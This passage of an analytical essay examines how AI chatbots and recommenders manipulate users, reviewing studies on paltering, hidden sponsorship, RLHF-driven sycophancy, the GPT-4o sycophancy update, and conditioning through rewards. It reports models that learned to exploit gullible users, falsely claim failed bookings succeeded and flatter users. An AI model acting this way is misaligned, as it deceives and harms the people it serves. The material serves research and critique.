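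That average includes conversations in which the model, once it had to stick to facts, ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect. The researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

The complaint about speed does not apply to paltering, because a listener who took the time to check every claim would find nearly all of them true. She can discount a one-sided case only if she can guess what it leaves out. The saver would know to ask a fund company's salesman about charges, but she asked the chatbot for a comparison and so had reason to expect it to mention anything that counted against the fund. The defence of one-sided advocacy therefore fails in her case. It is also weak in the conspiracy conversations. A barrister may argue one side of an open question, but these models were defending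 conspiracy theories when the evidence had already settled the question.

### A hidden sponsor

A commission gives the chatbot's owner a reason to leave out the charge. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested paid promotion on 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better or worse on average than the rest.

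| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot actively promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

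The accuracy column shows the share of the books people named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

The warning and labels lowered the rate of sponsored choices by less than 6 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. A defender of one-sided advocacy would have expected them to protect people, since they give listeners the information they need to discount what the chatbot says. The chatbot's tactics may explain why they didn't do more. Those most closely tied to a sponsored choice were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly, which a label on the sponsored book doesn't reveal.

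There is only thin evidence that the promotion left nobody worse off. Readers kept their chosen book instead of taking a dollar about as often after active promotion as after a plain search, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Once readers learned about the promotion, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points, from around 35%, in all three groups where the chatbot had pushed sponsored titles. This suggests that some people objected to the influence when they understood it. The stakes were also low. If the saver's chatbot hedged about savings accounts in the same way, she could lose several thousand pounds in charges and have even less reason to suspect it.

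### Correcting a false belief

In the conspiracy experiments, the model that had to be truthful also argued against the theories, and it lowered belief by 11 points. It was as one-sided as the model arguing in favour and supplied facts just as fast. Few people would call this unfair, which suggests that speed and one-sidedness alone do not make persuasion unfair. A participant who checked carefully afterwards would find that nearly all the claims were true and that the omitted facts did not make the theory credible.

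Speed is therefore not wrong in itself, but it takes away the listener's chance to check what she hears, so she depends on whoever built or instructed the system for accurate and complete information. Hackenburg and colleagues reach a similar view about accuracy in their study of the debaters.

Developers can instruct a model to be truthful. That instruction cut the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and did not significantly weaken its corrections. Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models after allowing them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

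Correction afterwards also works, at least when it is immediate and specific. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, a second conversation rebutted each false claim. Participants' belief ended up about 6 points lower than before they had talked to any model. They benefited from someone having kept a record of what was false and telling them straight away.

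## Whether a system can manipulate without intending to

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue for. But the saver's chatbot may have learned in training to congratulate her on every transfer and to bring up her divorce, without anyone telling it to. If so, some philosophers would say it did not manipulate her, because nobody meant to.

### The argument from intention

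The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Manipulation requires an intention to influence someone.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. AI systems therefore cannot manipulate anyone.

Theorists who hold that manipulation requires intention use this requirement to tell purposeful influence from accidents, according to Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*. A companion post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), gives an example of an accident. Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him.

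Other philosophers think the premise is too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator aims to get someone to do something and is reckless about how. The manipulator need not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne imagines Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she has no conscious wish to. These arguments don't settle whether software can manipulate without intending to, since Joan has a mind and a motive of some kind.

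The Cardiff post therefore defines manipulation without reference to intention. On its definition, a behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of the reason the behaviour exists. In the post's example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to find videos that interest people, measured by viewing time. The algorithm ends up showing extreme right-wing propaganda, because sympathisers enjoy it and other people are too appalled to look away. The engineer did not foresee this, but the algorithm shows propaganda because it keeps people watching. The stranger's face is not manipulative, because its effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger has that face.

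This definition suits trained systems well, because training keeps whatever raised the score, but it may be too broad. If people took better care of puppies with large eyes, and such puppies became more common as a result, the definition seems to imply that puppies' eyes manipulate us.

Klenk's definition of manipulation as careless influence also doesn't require intention. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests looking at the function of the chosen means of influence. Suppose a company tunes a customer-service chatbot to increase sales, and the tuning keeps a phrase because it sells, whether or not it shows customers any reason to buy. The phrase is then manipulative, whatever anyone at the company intended.

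### Whether software can have intentions

The second premise looks obvious if intention requires consciousness. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use a thinner notion. It is one of four axes along which they describe manipulation by AI:

- **Incentive:** whether changing a person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or mood would raise the system's reward in training.
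- **Intent:** whether it makes sense to see the behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about its effect on some goal.
- **Covertness:** how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves her worse off.

Intent in this sense does not imply consciousness or moral status, so whether a given system has it is an empirical question, though researchers have not agreed on how to answer it. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition, by Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is the difficult condition to test. An assessor can see what a chatbot was rewarded for, but any expectations it has are encoded somewhere in its billions of numerical parameters.

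Carroll and colleagues also see a problem with leaving intent out. Systems try things at random during training, so a single covert, harmful action might count as manipulation even if the system never repeated it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, likewise use intent to exclude systems that manipulate only incidentally. An assessor can get most of the benefit of an intent requirement, without a theory of machine intention, by checking whether a tactic recurs across many conversations.

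Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be hidden. Franklin and colleagues treat covertness only as a useful proxy, because manipulation can be open, as in the case of the father who announces his guilt trip.

### Designers and responsibility

Some people accept that software has no intentions and say its designers are the real manipulators. That explanation fits a company that instructs its chatbot to promote a fund, but not the Instagram engineer, who only wanted to show people videos they would like.

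*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several other sources of intention, including the product's purpose and its user's aims. It also suggests relying on foreseeable effects, as negligence law does. Under that approach, an engineer may be at fault for failing to check what an algorithm had learned, even if he never meant to manipulate anyone.

Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for safety even when their systems behave unpredictably. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without treating the system as a person or a conscious being, and still hold humans responsible. Calling the chatbot manipulative therefore doesn't excuse the company. The designers should answer for how the saver was treated, but their responsibility is no reason to deny that the treatment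 was manipulative.

The argument from intention works only if manipulation requires conscious intention, and the cases of Joan and the algorithm give good reasons to think it doesn't. Whether manipulation arises without anyone asking for it depends on how developers train these systems.

### Why shaping the user can pay

In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a system to earn as much expected discounted reward as possible:

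*J*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here π is the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose each action, such as sending a reply or showing a video. The reward at step *t* is *r*ₜ, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Each reward depends on the system's action *a*ₜ and on the state of the world at that moment, *s*ₜ. The action also affects the next state:

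*r*ₜ = *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and *s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *P*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

For a chatbot, the state includes the user's beliefs, tastes and mood. The system can therefore increase its reward either by serving the user as she is or by changing her so that she gives higher ratings, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose a chatbot can give the saver honest, balanced answers, which earn a reward of 0.6 today and 0.6 next week. It can instead tell her exciting stories about people who got rich from shares. These earn only 0.4 today, but they give her a taste for such stories, so telling them earns 0.9 next week. A system that maximises only today's reward answers honestly, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. If it maximises the total of both rewards, it tells the stories and shapes her taste, because 1.3 is more than 1.2.

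With discounting, shaping has the higher return when 0.4 + 0.9γ is greater than 0.6 + 0.6γ, which is when γ is above two-thirds. A developer who raised γ from 0.5 to 0.9 to make the chatbot give more weight to later rewards would also make shaping the better strategy, without having thought about the saver's tastes.

An incentive of this kind does not guarantee the behaviour. The system has to try the exciting stories and receive the poor first rating, then the better one, often enough for training to reinforce the pattern. Carroll and colleagues list limited data and insufficient training among the reasons this may not happen.

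A short horizon does not guarantee honesty either. If flattery earned 0.7 today, even a system that counted only the first step would choose it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the developers push for reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

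Suppose a model initially agrees with users' false claims 20 per cent of the time, and that every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction. At β = 1, the model agrees about 40 per cent of the time, and at β = 2 about 65 per cent. A one-point gap means that raters prefer the agreeing reply 73 per cent of the time, so developers can turn a moderate bias among raters into a much stronger habit in the model. A model that never agreed with false claims would not change, because multiplying a rate of zero still gives zero.

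In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose a penalty on agreement just high enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

### Recommender systems

Researchers studied this incentive in recommender systems before they studied it in chatbots. In a model by Evans and Kasirzadeh, which Carroll and colleagues adapt, a recommender chooses posts according to the user's state, and the posts then affect that state. A recommender that optimises the sum of its rewards has an incentive to move the user towards states where later rewards are easier to get. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this user tampering.

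It is hard to show that a real platform manipulates its users by changing their tastes. Tastes change anyway, so researchers try to estimate the "natural shifts" that would have happened without the recommender. They also have to choose what would replace it, which could be posts in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Some systems are also meant to change their users, such as software that orders maths exercises to help students learn.

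Carroll and colleagues point to suggestive evidence. Changes to recommender algorithms can affect users' moods, beliefs and preferences, and companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings. The systems may have learned that such posts attract clicks, though supply and demand among the people posting probably explain part of it. Several platforms have considered optimising for longer-term measures, partly to get rid of clickbait. That could remove the immediate reward for clickbait but reward the system for shaping users over months.

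### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on those ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

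| Conversation | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, even with practical advice |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user going ahead and having a good experience | Leave out the dangers |
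| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These behaviours emerged within a few rounds. The researchers also saw them in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

A model might be expected to learn bad habits from users who reward them, so Williams and colleagues made only some users in the therapy-style conversations "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the researchers stopped telling it that those users were gullible.

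An assessor who looked only at average behaviour would miss this, because the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

The remedies also worked poorly. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, barely reduced the harm in therapy-style conversations but improved the model's test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to ask questions that could discourage users from booking, such as whether they were sure about New York in this weather.

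Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. In these notes, the model often showed a willingness to deceive gullible users, nearly always claiming it was for their own good. This looks like intent as Carroll and colleagues use the term. But written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces a reply, and the model seemed able to justify whatever training had rewarded, so the notes are weak evidence of a plan. The difference in how the model treated the two groups is much better evidence of manipulation, and it doesn't depend on the notes being accurate.

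No real people took part in the study, and the conversations were only one or two turns long. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. The results show that training can teach a model to find and exploit gameable users if they exist, but provide little evidence of how many there are.

### What real users reward

Later work has begun to fill that gap. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's chatbot on the heart symbols that users attach to replies they love, which appear on only about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

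A small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7 per cent and lowered the helpfulness score by 4 per cent. A weight three times larger raised hearts by 28 per cent and lowered helpfulness by 16 per cent. The chatbot became more cheerful. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and in some cases the chatbot answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Exploiting a measure this crudely hardly counts as manipulating anyone, but it does show that training on real users' reactions can produce behaviour nobody wanted. Han and colleagues compared types of conversation rather than types of user, so they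 did not test whether the chatbot treated more suggestible people differently.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They counted conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, or in which users left value judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

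In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This supports the main assumption Williams and colleagues had to make, that some people approve of replies that may be bad for them. It does not prove that the replies caused harm, since the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and some users may really want to defer to a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the riskier ones, so replacing users' ratings with a better-designed score may not be enough.

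### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of unwanted influence from training is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy.

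The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the shift worse. This was its own early assessment. OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

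Before release, OpenAI's tests of the update on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would likely do well. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, and research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process.

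Expert testers who talked to the model came closest to catching the problem. Some said it "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The rollback removed only the update, not GPT-4o itself, whose later withdrawal some users grieved. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

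OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with the saver in the two-step example. There, the system that looks further ahead is the one that shapes her taste, and by the second week she sincerely prefers the exciting stories. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. A company would then know what the saver wanted before the chatbot influenced her, although it might have commercial reasons to ignore her answer.

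## Conditioning through rewards

Developers shape a chatbot by rewarding some of its replies in training. Its replies can also reward the user, for example by congratulating a saver each time she moves money into a savings fund. If the congratulations lead her to make more transfers, the chatbot has conditioned her, whether or not anyone planned it.

### How conditioning differs from informing, paying and habit

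Psychologists call this use of rewards and penalties operant conditioning. The idea goes back to Edward Thorndike, whose "law of effect" holds that an action closely followed by satisfaction is more likely to recur.

Conditioning influences people through what followed their earlier choices, and the reward can be as slight as a warm sentence. It needs no announced terms, unlike a bank's offer of £100 to open an account, which a saver can weigh beforehand. It also differs from informing her, as a chatbot does when it tells her about a fund's 1.5 per cent charge. These three kinds of influence overlap, since a good result is also evidence that the choice was a good one, and wages condition people as well as paying them.

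A habit is a tendency to repeat an action because one has often done it before, even when no reward follows. Rewards start many habits, but researchers can model the effects of reward and habit separately. *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule* compares models of mice pressing a lever for food. Some of the models learn only from rewards, while others also tend to repeat earlier choices.

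### Why unpredictable rewards have lasting effects

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which actions earn a reward. A continuous schedule rewards every action. A variable-ratio schedule gives a reward after an unpredictable number of actions, and slot machines use a version in which every play has the same chance of winning. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, behaviour rewarded continuously is learned quickly but also fades quickly once the rewards stop. Variable-ratio schedules produce more frequent responses, which continue for much longer after rewards stop. Psychologists call this difference in persistence the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

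One explanation for why people persist longer when irregular rewards stop is that they take longer to notice the change. If a machine pays out on 70 per cent of plays, the chance of three losses in a row is less than 3 per cent, so a player who sees them has good reason to think something has changed. If it pays out on 30 per cent, she needs ten losses in a row for equally strong evidence. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes an explanation of this kind. Two older theories treat persistence as learned behaviour. In one, the player has learned to carry on while frustrated, and in the other, she has learned that a run of failures tends to end in a win.

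*Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* points out that most tests of the effect have used animals. James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, tested it on 122 people with a simulated slot machine. In each round, participants could stake 3p or skip. One group won 30 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, with an average prize of 20p. Once a player had won £10, the machine stopped paying out, without warning, for the last 50 rounds.

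While the machine was still paying, the players with frequent wins gambled for longer. Once the wins stopped, the players gambled less as their losses mounted, but those used to rare wins persisted longer, particularly if they had to wait ten seconds between rounds instead of three. Unpredictable rewards therefore help a behaviour continue after the rewards end, but they do not always produce more of it while the rewards last.

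### How timing can bias a learner

A simple rule describes how someone might learn from rewards:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

*Q* is the value the learner expects from an action, *r* is the reward she receives, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves her expectation. Suppose a warm reply counts as 1 and a flat one as 0, α is 0.3, and the saver starts with *Q* = 0 for making a transfer. The first warm reply raises *Q* to 0.30. The second adds 0.3 × 0.70, bringing *Q* to 0.51, and the third adds 0.3 × 0.49, bringing it to 0.657. Each warm reply adds less than the one before because she increasingly expects a warm reply.

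Two options can give rewards equally often and still end up with different values. Suppose a learner tries buttons A and B six times each, and each gives a reward three times. A gives its rewards on the first three tries, so its value rises to 0.657 and then falls to 0.225. B gives its rewards on the last three tries and finishes at 0.657. If the learner favours the option with the higher value, she now prefers B.

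She learns only about the option she picks, and anyone who controls the timing of the rewards can exploit that too. Suppose both buttons carry a reward in the first three rounds and she happens to press A each time. She never sees B's rewards, which have run out by the time she tries it. Her estimated value is then 0.657 for A and still 0 for B.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, simulated learners of this kind choosing between two options over 100 rounds, with each option carrying a reward in exactly 25 rounds. Placing all the target option's rewards at the start and the other's at the end led learners to choose the target 55 per cent of the time. A fixed schedule calculated from the learning rule raised this to 64 per cent, and a program that adjusted the rewards after every choice raised it to 70 per cent. When the schedules were designed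 for a different model of learning, the last two figures fell to 53 and 52 per cent. Whoever arranges the rewards therefore needs a fairly accurate model of how the learner learns.

### Steering real people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a task. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer the network's choices. They used the network because training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many rounds. Finally, they tested the adversary on volunteers recruited online.

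| Task | What the adversary controlled | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the left or right square, 100 times | Which choices earned 1 cent | 157 | 70% chose the target, against 50% for an even split |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | The order of the shapes | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner for ten rounds, adversary seeking profit | How much the partner repaid | 209 | The adversary earned more than with random repayments |
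| The same investment task, adversary seeking equal earnings | How much the partner repaid | 155 | A smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

The second task shows that the method can exploit lapses of attention, but only the other tasks involve conditioning. In the first task, the adversary again had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It tended to reward the target heavily at the start and then less often, which saved rewards without weakening the preference. Once a person had settled on the target, the adversary placed the other square's rewards in rounds where she was unlikely to find them. If she chose the other square, it briefly increased the target's rewards.

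In the investment task, the partner received three times the amount the person invested and chose how much to return. The profit-seeking adversary built trust by repaying generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round.

The simple learning rule only roughly matches how people choose. An adversary trained against that rule produced a bias of only 58 per cent when used on the network that imitated human choices.

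Dan and Loewenstein had meanwhile invited other researchers to compete at the two-option task under the same limit of 25 rewards per option. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem submitted the most effective entry, which they describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). Their program first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. If a participant tried the other option, the program stopped the pattern until they had committed to the target again.

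The 262 people assigned to this program chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, about the same as in the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues. But the program's designers had relied on intuition rather than a mathematical model of choice. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of them recalls that colleagues who tried early versions kept saying they had figured out the logic. The team's best fixed schedule, which could not respond to people's choices, reached about 64 per cent.

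Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think the regular pattern itself attracted people, and it may have. But the program also hid the other option's rewards, so the target was more rewarding in most people's experience. Ordinary learning from rewards could explain part of the result, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the possible causes.

The participants tried to earn as much as they could but ended up with about 25 cents, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. The loss was tiny, but so was the amount at stake. The participants also knew nothing about the two options except what they learned from the rewards, whereas people using a phone usually have other reasons for what they do.

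### Notifications, feeds, streaks and praise

Many products arrange rewards in similar ways. A notification may bring a message from a friend or an advertisement, so opening the app is rewarding only some of the time. Each swipe in a video feed may or may not bring up a video the user likes. The feed is unpredictable even if nobody designs it to be, because recommender systems often show users videos they don't like. An operator can also time rewards deliberately, for example by holding back notifications of "likes" until a user has been away for a day.

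A streak counts consecutive days of use and penalizes a missed day by resetting the count to zero. It resembles the winning program's interrupted pattern, except that the user can see the rule. A companion chatbot that sounds hurt when someone says goodbye also penalizes the user for leaving.

These similarities do not show how much such features increase use, because people open messages partly to hear from their friends. A company could measure the effect by withholding a feature from randomly chosen users and comparing how often they return with how often other users do.

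There is better evidence on praise from chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 11 language models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

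Training on users' ratings helps explain that tendency. Cheng and colleagues tested how the tendency affects users in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Some participants imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, all participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table compares average ratings after approval with those after disapproval.

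| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, discussed live | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where people knew the history of the conflict and had probably made up their minds already. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault after approving replies, compared with 75 per cent after disapproving ones. One likely reason is that approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

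People nonetheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the live experiment and the one that varied tone, they trusted the approving AI 6 to 9 per cent more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return with similar questions.

Approval could therefore condition a user in two ways, by rewarding her for consulting the chatbot and for the conduct she describes to it. But Cheng and colleagues studied single encounters and asked about intentions rather than counting how often people came back. They also had no neutral comparison, because people often read neutral replies as approval, so the 13 per cent difference could mean that praise attracts users, that criticism puts them off, or both.

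### When conditioning is unfair

Parents, teachers and employers all reward behaviour, so conditioning cannot be unfair in itself. A tutor who praises a pupil for solving an equation encourages her to keep working and tells her that her answer is right. If he praised every answer, she might study just as long, but she would lose a way of noticing mistakes. Users of a sycophantic chatbot are in a similar position. Study participants often called the approving models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the more objective they thought a model was, the more its approval swayed them.

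A streak is harder to judge. Suppose a woman turns on streaks in a language app because she wants to practise Spanish every day. On day 200, she rushes through the shortest lesson at five to midnight to save the count. She chose the goal and the method, but the app counts days, which are only loosely related to how much Spanish she learns. The streak is still fair if she can pause or drop it easily. It would be much harder to defend if the company kept streaks after its own trials showed that they raised daily use without improving anyone's Spanish. Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence fits that case well.

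A feed tuned for time spent rewards watching because the company wants people to watch. Its defenders can say that the viewer benefits because she enjoys each clip. That is a good answer if, on reflection, she would still choose to watch for two hours. If she meant to stay for ten minutes, her enjoyment explains why she kept watching, but it does not show that she spent the evening as she would have wished.

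These cases suggest asking whether the rewards follow something the person has her own reasons to want. But a good aim may not be enough to make conditioning fair. The adversary that sought equal earnings steered people towards a fair result without telling them its plan. Few people would object strongly, because investors saw every repayment and had good reason to invest more with a partner who repaid them. The adversary in the two-square task, however, hid half the evidence, so its rewards taught people something false about their options. Conditioning is therefore unfair if it serves someone else's aim at the person's expense or misleads her about what her choices are worth.

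Consent helps when the person understands the arrangement and can leave it. The language learner's consent counts for more than a click on an app's terms of service, which rarely describe how the app times its rewards. Even informed consent weakens with time. If she says on day 200 that she still wants the streak, the streak itself may be part of the reason. An app could ask her at the start how long she wants the streak to run, and switch it off at the end of that period unless she renews it.

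Disclosure helps if it gives people the information that the rewards conceal. Telling players in the competition that both options carried 25 rewards would have given them a reason to explore the one they were neglecting. A notice that an app "uses variable rewards" gives a user much less to act on. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a reply less if they believed it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. The AI label didn't include a warning that the speaker tended to approve of almost anything, so a more specific label might work better.

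The effect of disclosure also depends on why people persist. If gamblers continue because they haven't noticed that a machine has stopped paying, telling them should make them stop. If they have learned to persist through frustration, they may continue anyway. James and colleagues did not tell their players, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether it amounts to addiction

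These experiments recorded choices between two squares, rounds of gambling without a win, and people's stated willingness to consult a chatbot again, which is not enough to call an app addictive. Cheng and colleagues use the word "dependence" in their title, but someone can intend to return to an adviser without depending on it. Addiction usually means that a person has lost some control over a behaviour and suffers for it. James and colleagues include failed attempts to stop, gambling more than intended, and chasing losses among the signs of problem gambling.

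The argument for using the word is that phones resemble slot machines. James and colleagues describe earlier research which found that frequent gamblers took longer than recreational ones to stop responding once rewards ended. Long exposure to gambling's reward schedules might have caused this, and a phone offers a comparable schedule all day.

But people who find it hard to stop may also be more likely to become frequent gamblers in the first place. The more impulsive players in the Nottingham experiment persisted longer, although they had all used the same machine for a short time. Researchers also disagree about whether the risk lies in particular games or in features that many games share. A game's popularity is not a reliable measure of its risk, since lotteries are among the most frequently played games and are generally considered low-risk.

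A study could settle the matter for apps by varying the reward schedule at random over months, then recording whether users tried and failed to cut down, and how it harmed them. An assessor can object to a particular design without waiting for such a study. If a chatbot's congratulations lead the saver to transfer money she had meant to keep for emergencies, she is worse off even if she could stop at any time.

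## Herding through real or simulated crowds

In the sixth week, the saver's chatbot told her that most people her age had already moved their savings. If the remark influenced her, it did so by herding rather than by reward, because it was about what other people had done. An AI system can herd people by showing them a real crowd, describing one or simulating one.

### Why people follow others

Someone choosing between a full restaurant and an empty one may reasonably infer that the full one is better. Psychologists call this informational influence, because the person treats other people's choices as evidence. Normative influence comes from wanting to fit in, and it can affect even someone who is sure the crowd is wrong.

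In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Before they answered, he had the other people in the room all give the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, yet participants went along with the group on about 32 per cent of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). When one other person gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5 per cent.

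Disclosure may affect the two kinds of influence differently. Telling someone that a crowd is fake should destroy its value as evidence, but they may still feel pressure to agree with it.

### How a few early choices can mislead everyone

People can herd even if they care only about being right. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains this through informational cascades, in which each person does best to copy those before her, whatever her own information suggests. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

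Suppose people choose one at a time between funds A and B. Each person does private research, which points to the better fund 70 per cent of the time. She can see what earlier people chose but not what their research showed. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own research.

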